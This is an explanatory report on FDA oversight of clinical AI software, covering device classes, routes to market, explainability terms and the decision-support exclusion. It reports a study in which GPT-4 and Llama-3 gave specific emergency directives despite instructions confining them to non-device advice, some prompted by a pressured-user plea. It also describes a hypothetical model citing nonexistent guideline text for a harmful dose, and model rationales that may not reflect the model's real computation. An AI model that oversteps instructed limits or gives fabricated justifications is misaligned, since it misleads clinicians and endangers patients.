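# Explainability Requirements for Clinical AI Software under FDA Oversight, and Their Relation to Safety Assurance

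## How the FDA oversees clinical AI, and what transparency and explanation mean

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety and effectiveness of medical devices sold in the United States. It regulates some software as well, including software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to outline a tumor on a scan or flag an irregular heartbeat. The agency's list of authorized AI devices begins in 1995, and most of its products are for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

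Each product is built around a model, a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new input data. In most current devices, a training procedure created the model by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs matched known examples, instead of a person writing its rules by hand. Such a model can be accurate even when nobody, including its maker, can say why it gave a certain output for a certain patient. One response is to ask for reasons that a clinician can understand. Another is to test the model thoroughly and accept that its inner workings remain obscure. Both aim at safety assurance, the reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a device's risks are acceptable for its intended use. People disagree about how much the reasons add to the testing, and their dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the FDA can demand and what it means by words such as "transparency".

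### When software is a device

The FDA can regulate software as a device only if the software meets the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software meets this definition if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate a disease or other condition, regardless of the technique it uses. For example, a short formula that calculates a drug dose can be a device, but a neural network that schedules operating rooms is not.

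Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It excluded software for running a health care facility, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for keeping electronic patient records, and for storing, transferring or displaying certain data. It also excluded software that advises health professionals, provided the software meets four criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that meets all four is non-device decision support. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA interprets the statute to mean that any function analyzing a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor system, is still a device, however clearly it presents its reasons. Most AI devices are for radiology, so most of the field remains under FDA oversight.

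The FDA applies the device definition separately to each function of a product, meaning each distinct purpose the product serves. A single hospital program may therefore combine a record system that is not a device with a scan analyzer that is. Some functions meet the definition, but the FDA currently considers their risk so low that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against them. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return an excluded function to device regulation by a final order, after notice and comment, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

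### Three risk classes and three routes to market

Every device belongs to class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk). General controls apply to all three classes and include registering the maker's establishment, listing the device, reporting adverse events and maintaining a quality management system. For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device, such as a specific test or labeling statement. A device belongs in class III if general and special controls together cannot adequately contain its risks.

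The FDA has no separate device class for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA regulates AI devices as it does other devices, and has most often placed them in class II. A device's class largely determines its route to market, and each route has its own legal standard. The counts in the table come from *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) by the vendor IntuitionLabs, which sorted the FDA's published list of AI devices by submission number on September 5, 2026.

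| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker must show | Entries on the FDA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) premarket notification | A comparable device is already legally on the market; mostly class II | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo classification | No comparable device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 (2.5%) |
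| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from evidence about the device itself | 21 (1.3%) |

To show substantial equivalence, a maker compares its new product with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or differences that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA's draft guidance on what makers should submit, confirms that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a non-AI device with the same intended use. Reviewers base the comparison partly on performance tests, which can show that two products perform alike without showing how either arrives at its output.

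De Novo classification is for products without a predicate. A well-known example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in adults without a physician reviewing the image. A De Novo decision also creates a new device type. Later makers can use the first product as their predicate, so the conditions the FDA sets for that product carry over to its successors. The forty De Novo decisions therefore influence the field more than their share of the list would suggest.

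Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker has to supply clinical evidence, usually from dedicated investigations, and the FDA refers the first device of its kind to an outside advisory panel. Very few AI products have taken this route.

The list held 1,614 entries in September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Other recent counts are lower because they use earlier or differently compiled data. For example, Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices through December 5, 2025.

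FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. Staff identify entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorization decisions, or by the device's classification, so a product whose summary never mentions AI may be missing. Some devices also appear more than once, because a new version may need a new authorization. IntuitionLabs cites a peer-reviewed taxonomy that traced 1,016 authorizations to 736 unique devices. Neither problem is large enough to change the finding that most authorizations came through the 510(k) route.

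### What binds a maker and what only advises

The FDA publishes a lot about AI, but most of it is not legally binding. The binding rules have three layers. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is at the top. The regulations in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations come next, and they apply across many devices and cover matters such as quality systems and adverse event reports. The special controls for each type of class II device are the narrowest layer.

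Two recent orders show how specific that last layer is. On November 30, 2026, the FDA placed two kinds of software in class II with special controls. One predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue, and the other analyzes video from a camera capsule that a patient swallows. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the controls for the capsule software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The capsule software's classification had applied since December 2023, nearly three years before the order codified it. Searching only the published regulations can therefore miss conditions that already apply to a device type.

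FDA guidance, unlike statutes and regulations, is not binding. It gives the agency's current thinking, and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. The FDA uses "should" in guidance to mean that something is recommended but not required. When a guidance restates a binding duty, the duty comes from the statute or regulation it cites. Predetermined change control plans, for example, are covered by both statute and guidance. Once authorized, such a plan lets a maker change a model in specified ways without a new submission. Congress created the legal power to authorize these plans in 2022, but the FDA's August 2025 guidance on what to put in them is nonbinding.

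Some documents carry even less authority. The FDA announced its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices in the Federal Register as neither final nor for implementation. According to IntuitionLabs, it was still a draft in September 2026. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators offer their June 2024 transparency principles only as considerations. The FDA also labels its glossary of AI terms as neither guidance nor policy.

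Makers still have reason to take these recommendations seriously. In the draft, the FDA reminds them that reviewers may request any further information they need to evaluate a submission, so reviewers may ask about a missing recommended item in the middle of a review. Reviewers use their judgment on each application, and the maker can answer that other evidence meets the legal standard.

### Transparency, explainability and related terms

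The FDA's most careful definitions of transparency and explainability are in the joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. Logic means how the device arrived at a result, or the basis for its decision or action. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

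Under these definitions, explainability is one part of transparency, so a device can be largely transparent even if it offers little explanation of its outputs. A maker might publish the training data, the test results for each age group and every known failure, yet be unable to explain why the model called a particular scan abnormal. The words "when available" allow for this. The three regulators also qualify the point later, saying it is valuable to provide the logic when it is available and easily understood.

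The FDA's 2025 draft defines transparency by its effect on the user. Important information must be "both accessible and functionally comprehensible", and the agency links transparency to the device's usability as well as to information sharing. The definition does not mention logic, though the draft acknowledges the problem that leads people to ask for it, describing many models as opaque and reliant on correlations that may not correspond to any biologically plausible mechanism. The 2024 wording emphasized communicating the right facts clearly, and the 2025 wording adds an emphasis on whether users can find and use them.

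The glossary gives a third version. It has no entry for transparency, and it borrows its definition of explainability from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". It adds that the main intent is to answer why a system made a particular decision, which is a different requirement. A diagram of a network's layers represents a mechanism but doesn't show a physician why a patient's scan came back positive, while a list of the features that counted most for that scan helps explain the result but may not describe how the system works in general. The glossary also says explanation may help make systems transparent, whereas the 2024 principles treat it as part of transparency. The 2024 version is the most useful of the three for judging a product, because it makes explainability a matter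 of degree and ties it to a person's understanding.

"Interpretable" causes the most confusion of these words. In the glossary, interpretability concerns the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. An output of "0.20" is interpretable in this sense once the user knows that it means a 20 percent probability of breast cancer. Machine-learning researchers usually call a model interpretable only if it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. A network with millions of parameters can meet the glossary's definition without meeting this stricter one. From here on, "interpretable model" has the stricter meaning, which is the one that matters for arguments about explanation.

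A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced afterward by a separate method. The glossary has no entry for the term but gives examples, including saliency maps, which color the parts of an image said to have driven the output, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which gives each input a positive or negative number so that the numbers add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, whereas a post hoc method adds a second calculation, which is the one the user sees. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model computed, and it has to be measured because it cannot be judged from the explanation alone.

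FDA officials have sometimes sought a compromise. *Providing context to AI/ML products may address explainability says FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reported an agency expert's view that, because many products are black boxes, giving context for their outputs may help people trust the results. Such context is a form of transparency. It can help a nurse by showing that an alert is less reliable in children, but it does not explain why the alert sounded.

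Engineers often use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model and choose among candidates. In the draft, the FDA asks makers to avoid that usage and follows its quality regulation, where validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". Validation in this sense tests whether the device does its job, not how it does it, and the test data should be independent of the data used to build the model. The draft cites this definition to 21 CFR 820.3(z), part of a regulation that the FDA had arranged to largely replace with an international quality standard, ISO 13485, from February 2, 2026. The agency described the old and new requirements as substantially similar when taken as a whole.

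Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. For example, a radiologist might overlook a fracture they would have spotted unaided because the software marked the film as normal. Automation bias arises in the interaction between person and machine, so it differs from what the FDA calls AI bias, a model's tendency to produce systematically incorrect results. Regulators have hoped that giving users reasons for a model's output would counteract automation bias. In the 2024 principles, the FDA and its partners write that access to a model's logic helps one "critically assess the device and its output". This is a claim about human behavior, so only experiments with people can settle it.

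### Three examples

These definitions are easier to tell apart when applied to specific products. The three products below are invented, but each is of a familiar type.

Suppose a hospital uses a point-based risk score to decide which patients with pneumonia need intensive monitoring. The score gives 2 points for an age of 65 or over, 1 point for rapid breathing and 2 points for low blood pressure, and it recommends monitoring at 3 points or more. A 70-year-old with low blood pressure and normal breathing gets 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 points, so the score recommends monitoring. With normal blood pressure, the same patient would get 2 points, and the score would not recommend monitoring. Anyone can check this at the bedside. The score is an interpretable model, and the explanation of its output is complete because the calculation uses only the three items, their points and the threshold.

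Users cannot tell from the arithmetic why low blood pressure earns 2 points rather than 3, which patients supplied the data for the weights, or how many patients who score 4 later deteriorate. A fully explained score can still be badly wrong for patients at a different hospital. A product can also lack transparency even when its model is interpretable, for example if the vendor's software hides the formula and shows the nurse only the words "high risk".

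For example, a neural network might read a chest X-ray and report a probability of 0.87 that a lung has collapsed. Its maker has disclosed the intended use, the makeup of the training data, and the rates of missed and false findings at several hospitals. These disclosures provide considerable transparency but don't explain the individual result. The maker then adds a saliency map. A simple version calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colors the pixels with the largest effect. The importance of pixel *i* is the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's output and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness.

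The radiologist now sees a red patch over the upper left lung. The map marks a location but doesn't give a reason as a colleague would, because the patch may cover both the edge of the collapsed lung and a drainage tube that another doctor inserted to treat it. A network that had learned to recognize tubes would be useless for finding untreated cases, but its map could look much the same. It is also unclear whether the colored area reflects the network's calculation at all.

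The FDA's draft mentions heatmaps, which include saliency maps, among the visualizations that a user may be able to switch on and off. It recommends that makers describe how such configurable elements could affect the user's decisions. The draft therefore treats a saliency map as part of the user interface, which could help or harm those decisions, and not as evidence that the model reasons correctly.

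**A language model that writes out its reasons.** A physician enters a patient's history into a large language model, which has been trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words. The model answers that a blood clot in the lung is likely, and adds that the patient had surgery ten days ago, has a fast heart rate and reports pain on breathing in. The glossary lists free text as one form an explanation can take, and of the three products, this one's output most resembles a colleague's reasoning.

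The physician can check much of this explanation. The chart will show whether the surgery took place, and a clinical guideline will show whether these signs point toward a clot. These checks test the explanation as a justification, an argument that the conclusion is sound, but they do not show how the model reached that conclusion. The model produced both the diagnosis and the reasons by predicting words, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons name the inputs that had the most influence. The model might have given the same diagnosis, with different reasons, if the surgery had been deleted from the history.

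The model's stated reasons can influence its diagnosis only if it writes them first, because they then become part of the input from which it predicts the diagnosis. Even then, it may not mention other influences. Reasons written after the diagnosis are post hoc. Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, may also come with less disclosure. The Congressional Research Service lists opaque datasets among the particular concerns about it.

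No product of this type had reached the FDA's list by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist. In a discussion paper that August, the agency was still asking for views on how to regulate generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

Of the three, the language model would give the most natural-sounding explanations and the point score the least natural, but the order would be nearly reversed if they were ranked by how certain it is that the explanation matches the calculation.

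### Whether any rule requires an explanation

No general FDA rule requires an AI device to explain its individual outputs. The general controls cover areas such as registration, adverse event reports and quality systems. The standards for market entry are substantial equivalence and reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and a maker can meet either standard with a model that nobody can interpret. The FDA documents that discuss explanation are nonbinding, and the 2024 principles recommend providing a model's logic only when it is available.

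In 2022 Congress added a cybersecurity duty to the statute. Makers of devices that connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack must now include in their submissions a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale. Congress has enacted no comparable duty to give reasons for a model's outputs. The nearest recommendation in the 2025 draft is that makers explain in their submission how the device uses AI to achieve its intended use. That explanation covers the product as a whole and is written for the FDA's reviewers, so it would not tell a physician why the device produced a particular patient's result.

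No general rule requires clinical AI software to explain its outputs, but special controls differ by device type, and any binding duty to do so for a particular type would appear in its special controls. A manufacturer has to check its own product's classification to be sure. A reviewer can still ask how a model works when the performance data leave doubt about safety.

The statute comes closest to requiring software to explain its recommendations in its treatment of decision support, where explanation is a condition for staying outside device regulation. A company may still make advisory software that cannot show professionals the basis for its recommendations, but that software is a device and must go through the same classes and routes to market as any other.

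## Independent review: the condition that keeps decision support outside device regulation

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out the four criteria for excluding decision support software from device regulation. Each concerns what the maker intends the software to do. The FDA numbers them 1 to 4, but this section uses short names.

| Criterion | What the statute requires of the software's purpose | How the FDA reads it |
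|---|---|---|
| Signal (1) | Not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system | Repeated measurements form a pattern. A single reading at a clinic visit generally does not. |
| Information (2) | To display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to care. |
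| Recommendation (3) | To support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A list of options qualifies. A specific output or directive does not, and neither does advice to patients. |
| Review (4) | To enable the professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not to have the professional rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient | The professional needs enough information, in plain language, and enough time to consider it. |

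The signal and information criteria sort software by the data it uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A program can list approved drugs for lung cancer without being a device if it uses the result of an authorized genetic test that a professional has typed in. If it instead reads the file of variants from the sequencing machine, it is a device.

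No explanation can change the result under those two criteria, so the review criterion matters only for software that works from the text and numbers in a patient's record, such as risk scores, rankings of treatments and language models. To meet this criterion, the maker must intend the software to enable review and must not intend professionals to rely primarily on its recommendations. The statute does not require any professional to actually carry out a review.

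### What the FDA recommends for independent review

In its guidance of January 29, 2026, the FDA recommends that software makers provide four kinds of information. Only the underlying condition, that the software enable independent review, comes from the statute.

- **Intended use and user.** The software or its labeling should give the product's purpose, the type of professional who should use it and the patients it is for.
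- **Inputs.** It should identify the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- **Method, data and validation.** A plain-language account should summarize the general approach, which might be a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or AI. It should describe the data well enough for professionals to judge whether their own patients resemble the people in it. It should also give the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance varies widely or nobody has tested it.
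- **Patient-specific knowns and unknowns.** The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag problems such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The intended use, the list of inputs and the description of the method are the same for every patient, so a maker can put them in the labeling. The patient-specific information has to come with each output, so it is the hardest of the four to provide when the model is opaque.

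The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the basis for the software's recommendations, however complex the software is and even if it is proprietary. A maker therefore cannot use trade secrets or difficult mathematics as an excuse for omitting it. The description concerns the underlying sources, and the FDA does not ask the maker to publish the model's code or parameters. In 2026 the agency added that makers should avoid information overload and put the most decision-relevant information first, so a maker could fail by providing too much material as well as too little.

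Two of the FDA's examples show that a program's legal status can depend on the information it supplies about its evidence, even if the algorithm is the same. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with a similar diagnosis and demographics. It meets the review criterion because it describes how its developers selected the studies, supplies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way and clearly identifies its inputs, but it fails the criterion because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the closest studies.

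In a third example, a machine-learning program suggests follow-up options after a yearly mammogram. Its developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labeling covers the purpose, users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still considers the program a device, for three reasons. The professional cannot tell which information the software took from the record or from the radiologist's report. The labeling does not show whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. The professional also cannot tell which key variables influenced the recommendations.

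By asking for the missing variables, the FDA comes close to asking for an explanation of the output. An interpretable model would show these variables directly, while a post hoc method such as SHAP would estimate them. The agency does not specify how a maker should identify the variables or how closely the list must match the model's calculation. A reader who never tested an explanation might therefore accept it as meeting the guidance even if it matched the calculation poorly.

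Makers may also need usability testing to find out whether professionals can use the material. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff were asked what kind of test would suffice. They said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request usability evidence if it doubted that a product met the review criterion.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

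The FDA published draft guidance on decision support in 2017 and 2019, and a final version in September 2022. It replaced the final version with a revision on January 6, 2026, which it reissued on January 29 to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The law firm found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and the statutory criteria have not changed.

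The largest practical change concerns single recommendations. In 2022 the FDA read the recommendation criterion as requiring a list of options. Its staff explained in a webinar that October that people are more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information, a form of automation bias. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 approach added conditions not in the statute. The approach was also awkward in practice, because developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate.

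The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the recommendation criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such software as potentially non-device, but under the FDA's account it remains a device, and the agency could revise its guidance and enforce the requirements. The enforcement discretion policy also covers a single risk score where one score is clinically appropriate.

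The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but it narrowed its reasoning in 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. The attorney Brad Thompson objected that Congress had never mentioned time-critical decisions, as reported in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*. In 2026 the FDA dropped the condition from the recommendation criterion and kept it under the review criterion. The remaining reason is closer to the statute's words, because a professional who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation cannot review it independently.

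These two changes make independent review more important. In 2022, the list requirement was meant to keep professionals from accepting a single answer too readily. For software under the new enforcement policy, that protection has to come from the information supplied with the answer and from having time to read it.

Covington points out that the FDA defined neither "clinically appropriate" nor "time critical". The guidance lists AI among the methods a maker might summarize and includes the mammogram example, so Covington slightly overstates when it calls the guidance silent on AI. But the FDA does not discuss how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. Software that advises patients or caregivers fails the recommendation criterion however good its explanations are. The FDA refers makers of such software to other policies, under which it leaves some low-risk software alone, such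 as tools that help patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments. Earlier drafts proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer-facing decision support, but neither final version included it.

### Where the line falls

In the 2026 guidance, the FDA explains its policy on single recommendations by describing an acceptable product and then changing one or two features. The table lists some of these pairs and the criterion each changed product fails.

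| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA oversight continues | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Review |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency | Review |
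| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Review |
| Drafts a report and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings | Signal |

The two cardiovascular examples show that urgency is a separate issue from explainability. Suppose both products use the same simple formula and display every step. A physician who sees a high long-term risk can read the supporting studies before the next appointment, but one who sees a high risk for the next 24 hours may have to decide at once whether to send the patient home. The formula is equally interpretable in both cases, but only the first physician has time to use the explanation.

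The FDA therefore relies on the professional's review when there is time for one and on its own oversight otherwise. This division is reasonable, but the boundary is hard to locate. At the March town hall, the FDA said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass the review criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Yet the agency classifies software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical without saying how far ahead the software predicts. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more clearly a device under the FDA's interpretation. That interpretation is relevant to tools such as the Epic sepsis model that run inside hospital record systems.

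In the radiology pair, the software that drafts the report never receives the scan, so a radiologist's reading always comes before the software's conclusion. This prevents the software from misreading an image, but not from drawing a bad inference from the radiologist's words. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the commentator Lotter cites, among other risks, that the professional may not catch a wrong recommendation.

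### A language model that cites guidelines

A hospital might give its physicians a language model that reads a patient's record, recommends a treatment and cites a clinical guideline in support. At the town hall, someone asked the FDA how the review criterion applies to such models. Staff replied that software using a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Staff did not rule out such software, but they restated the statutory test without applying it.

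The maker could easily follow some of the FDA's recommendations, such as stating an intended use, listing the parts of the record that the model received and flagging missing laboratory results. The training data are harder to describe, because a general model learns from an enormous body of text that is not a sample of patients. A physician has no good way to find out whether that text represents people like the patient being treated. The maker would therefore have to rely more on clinical tests of the finished product.

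Xu (2026) argues in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that generative language models fail the review criterion in three ways. First, the actual basis for a model's recommendation is probabilities over successive pieces of text, which no clinician can usefully inspect, and a rationale the model writes afterward is only more output. Second, the model may invent citations or cite real sources that don't support the claim. Third, a single confident recommendation can hide how uncertain the model is.

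Xu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical 82-year-old patient who has an irregular heartbeat and needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The patient weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice daily when a patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model extracts the numbers correctly but recommends 5 mg twice daily and cites guideline language that does not exist. A busy physician approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

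Whether the model fails the criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that led the model to recommend 5 mg, Xu is right, and many other AI programs would fail too, although the FDA said in 2022 that software developed with AI can meet the criteria. "Basis" could also mean the facts and sources a professional can use to judge the recommendation. If the software had shown the drug's real label, the physician in Xu's case could have judged the dose in under a minute by comparing three numbers with it.

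On this second reading, better design can solve part of the problem. The FDA already suggests that software warning of drug interactions link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source. A language model could display the original passage beside the patient's values, which would make a false citation easy to spot. Omissions would still be hard to catch. If a guideline supports a drug but the model misses an allergy recorded years earlier, nothing in the cited passage would alert the physician.

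In the FDA's examples, the chemotherapy program passes because it gives the basis for its ranking, while the mammogram program fails partly because it does not show which variables influenced its output. The agency has not said whether a language model with excellent sources and an unknown internal process is more like the chemotherapy program or the mammogram program.

### The argument behind the exclusion, and the objections

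The FDA described the Cures Act exclusions in 2022 as a recognition that certain digital health products are low risk. For decision support, the reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The maker gives the professional the information needed to judge the basis of a recommendation.
2. A trained professional with that information, and enough time, is able to review the basis independently.
3. A professional who is able to review the basis will not rely primarily on the recommendation.
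4. The professional's own judgment will then stop most wrong recommendations before they harm a patient.
5. FDA review before sale would therefore add little protection.

People think about medical textbooks in roughly this way. A textbook can contain a wrong dose, but its reader is a professional who can check the dose against other sources and the patient.

The FDA's recommendations mostly address the first two premises. The third premise is the weakest, because users who can check a recommendation may not do so. It is a prediction about behavior that experiments on automation bias can test. The statutory criterion depends on what the maker intends, so software can qualify even if most of its users never open the supporting material.

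One objection is that professionals have little time even when a decision is not urgent. The time-critical rule would not have protected Xu's patient, whose physician was working in a crowded outpatient clinic. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the same pressure affects how physicians use guidelines and textbooks, and that the FDA now asks makers to put the most important information first. This reply is partly fair, but the software, unlike a textbook, can produce an answer for a specific patient that the physician only has to approve.

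Industry lawyers make the opposite complaint, that the FDA worries too much about time. Cooley notes that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is thin support for a rule that determines the status of so many products. Still, the rule depends less on that paper than on the fact that reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes time, though the FDA lacks evidence on how much time is enough.

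Even full disclosure of an opaque model's data and test results can leave the reasons for an individual recommendation hidden. Suppose the disclosed studies show that the model's recommendations are right in 90 cases out of 100. The physician has good reason to trust the model in general, but cannot tell from them whether today's patient is one of the other ten. Such evidence supports relying on the software, but the exclusion is for software on which professionals do not primarily rely. A professional can still compare the recommendation with the patient's symptoms and a guideline, which is a real safeguard for familiar decisions but a weak one if the software is sold on its ability to find patterns physicians cannot see. Such software fits the device routes better, because there the FDA can examine the performance evidence on which everyone will rely.

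The exclusion also gives companies an incentive to describe their software as decision support. A company whose product is not a device avoids premarket submissions, registration and the duty to report adverse events. It can ask the FDA to determine the product's status, but the agency presents this as optional. Several of the FDA's examples specify that a professional should review, revise and finalize the output, and a company can easily add that statement to its labeling.

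The sentence is not enough by itself, since the product must also meet the other criteria and the FDA may ask for usability evidence. The incentive can also benefit the public, because a company that wants to stay outside device regulation has to explain its product better than it otherwise might. Both effects are plausible, but their relative size is hard to measure, partly because makers of non-device software do not have to send the FDA the adverse event reports that would show how often professionals miss the software's errors.

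### Device-like output from general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose language models usually state that the models are not intended for medical advice, which keeps them outside device regulation, but clinicians and patients use them for it anyway. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) examined whether instructions could keep two such models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, within the limits for non-device software.

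The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a physician's office, without FDA authorization. They instructed it to offer only information supporting or providing recommendations to a professional, and not to replace or direct the professional's judgment. They gave specific diagnostic or treatment directives, especially in severe acute illness, as an example of failure. They then asked for preventive care advice, followed by help with an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do, to test whether this made the model more likely to give such directives. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

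Both models stayed within the limits in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52 percent of Llama-3's were device-like, meaning they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment. The researchers repeated the test with a longer prompt that included 48 examples quoted from the FDA's 2022 guidance, but this did not reliably reduce device-like responses. The overall emergency rates did not change. After the intern's plea, the longer prompt lowered GPT-4's rate from 80 to 68 percent but raised Llama-3's from 36 to 76 percent.

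Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their table of selected recommendations casts some doubt on this. It shows Llama-3 advising aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. A professional would probably notice the error, but a frightened bystander might miss it. The researchers point out that the FDA has no category for software that advises bystanders, even though some device-like advice, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is standard first aid.

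The study's legal meaning is narrower than its percentages suggest. A specific answer in an emergency does not turn a general chatbot into a device, because device status depends on the maker's intended use, and the researchers list this among their limitations. An earlier version, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), called such responses noncompliant, but the published article replaced that word with "device-like". The study also did not score whether the models gave professionals a basis they could review. It does show that a company wanting to sell a language model as non-device decision support could not have relied on a prompt to keep it in that category. That would still be true for emergencies under the 2026 guidance, although a single diagnosis in a less urgent case might now fall under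 enforcement discretion.

No one appears to have replicated the study independently. The 2024 version reported only the short prompt, and the published article added the longer prompt and later versions of the same models. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

When the study appeared, the FDA had not authorized any language model for decision support. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company describes as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. The FDA's list, which is incomplete, still showed no such product in September 2026. The decision support exclusion could not have covered any advice UpDoc's model gives to patients, however clear its explanations were.

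## Disclosure: what makers of AI devices are asked to reveal

The maker of a regulated AI device informs three audiences. FDA reviewers read the maker's submission. Clinicians and other users read the screen and the labeling (the labels, instructions and other written matter that accompany a device). Everyone else relies mainly on the summary published after the FDA's decision. A fact may reach one audience but not the others, so when someone calls a device opaque, it matters which audience lacks the information.

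### Requests from 2019 to 2024

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) begins the history with a 2019 FDA discussion paper, which proposed a framework for software that changes after release and called for openness about modifications to the algorithm. The FDA followed it with an action plan in January 2021 and a public workshop on transparency that October. At the workshop, patients described concerns about the use of AI in their care. The public has also repeatedly asked the agency how it decides to authorize these devices.

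Also in October 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice. One is that users should have clear information about a product's intended use, its performance in relevant subgroups, the data used to train and test it, the inputs it accepts and its known limitations. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own version of the principles in January 2025.

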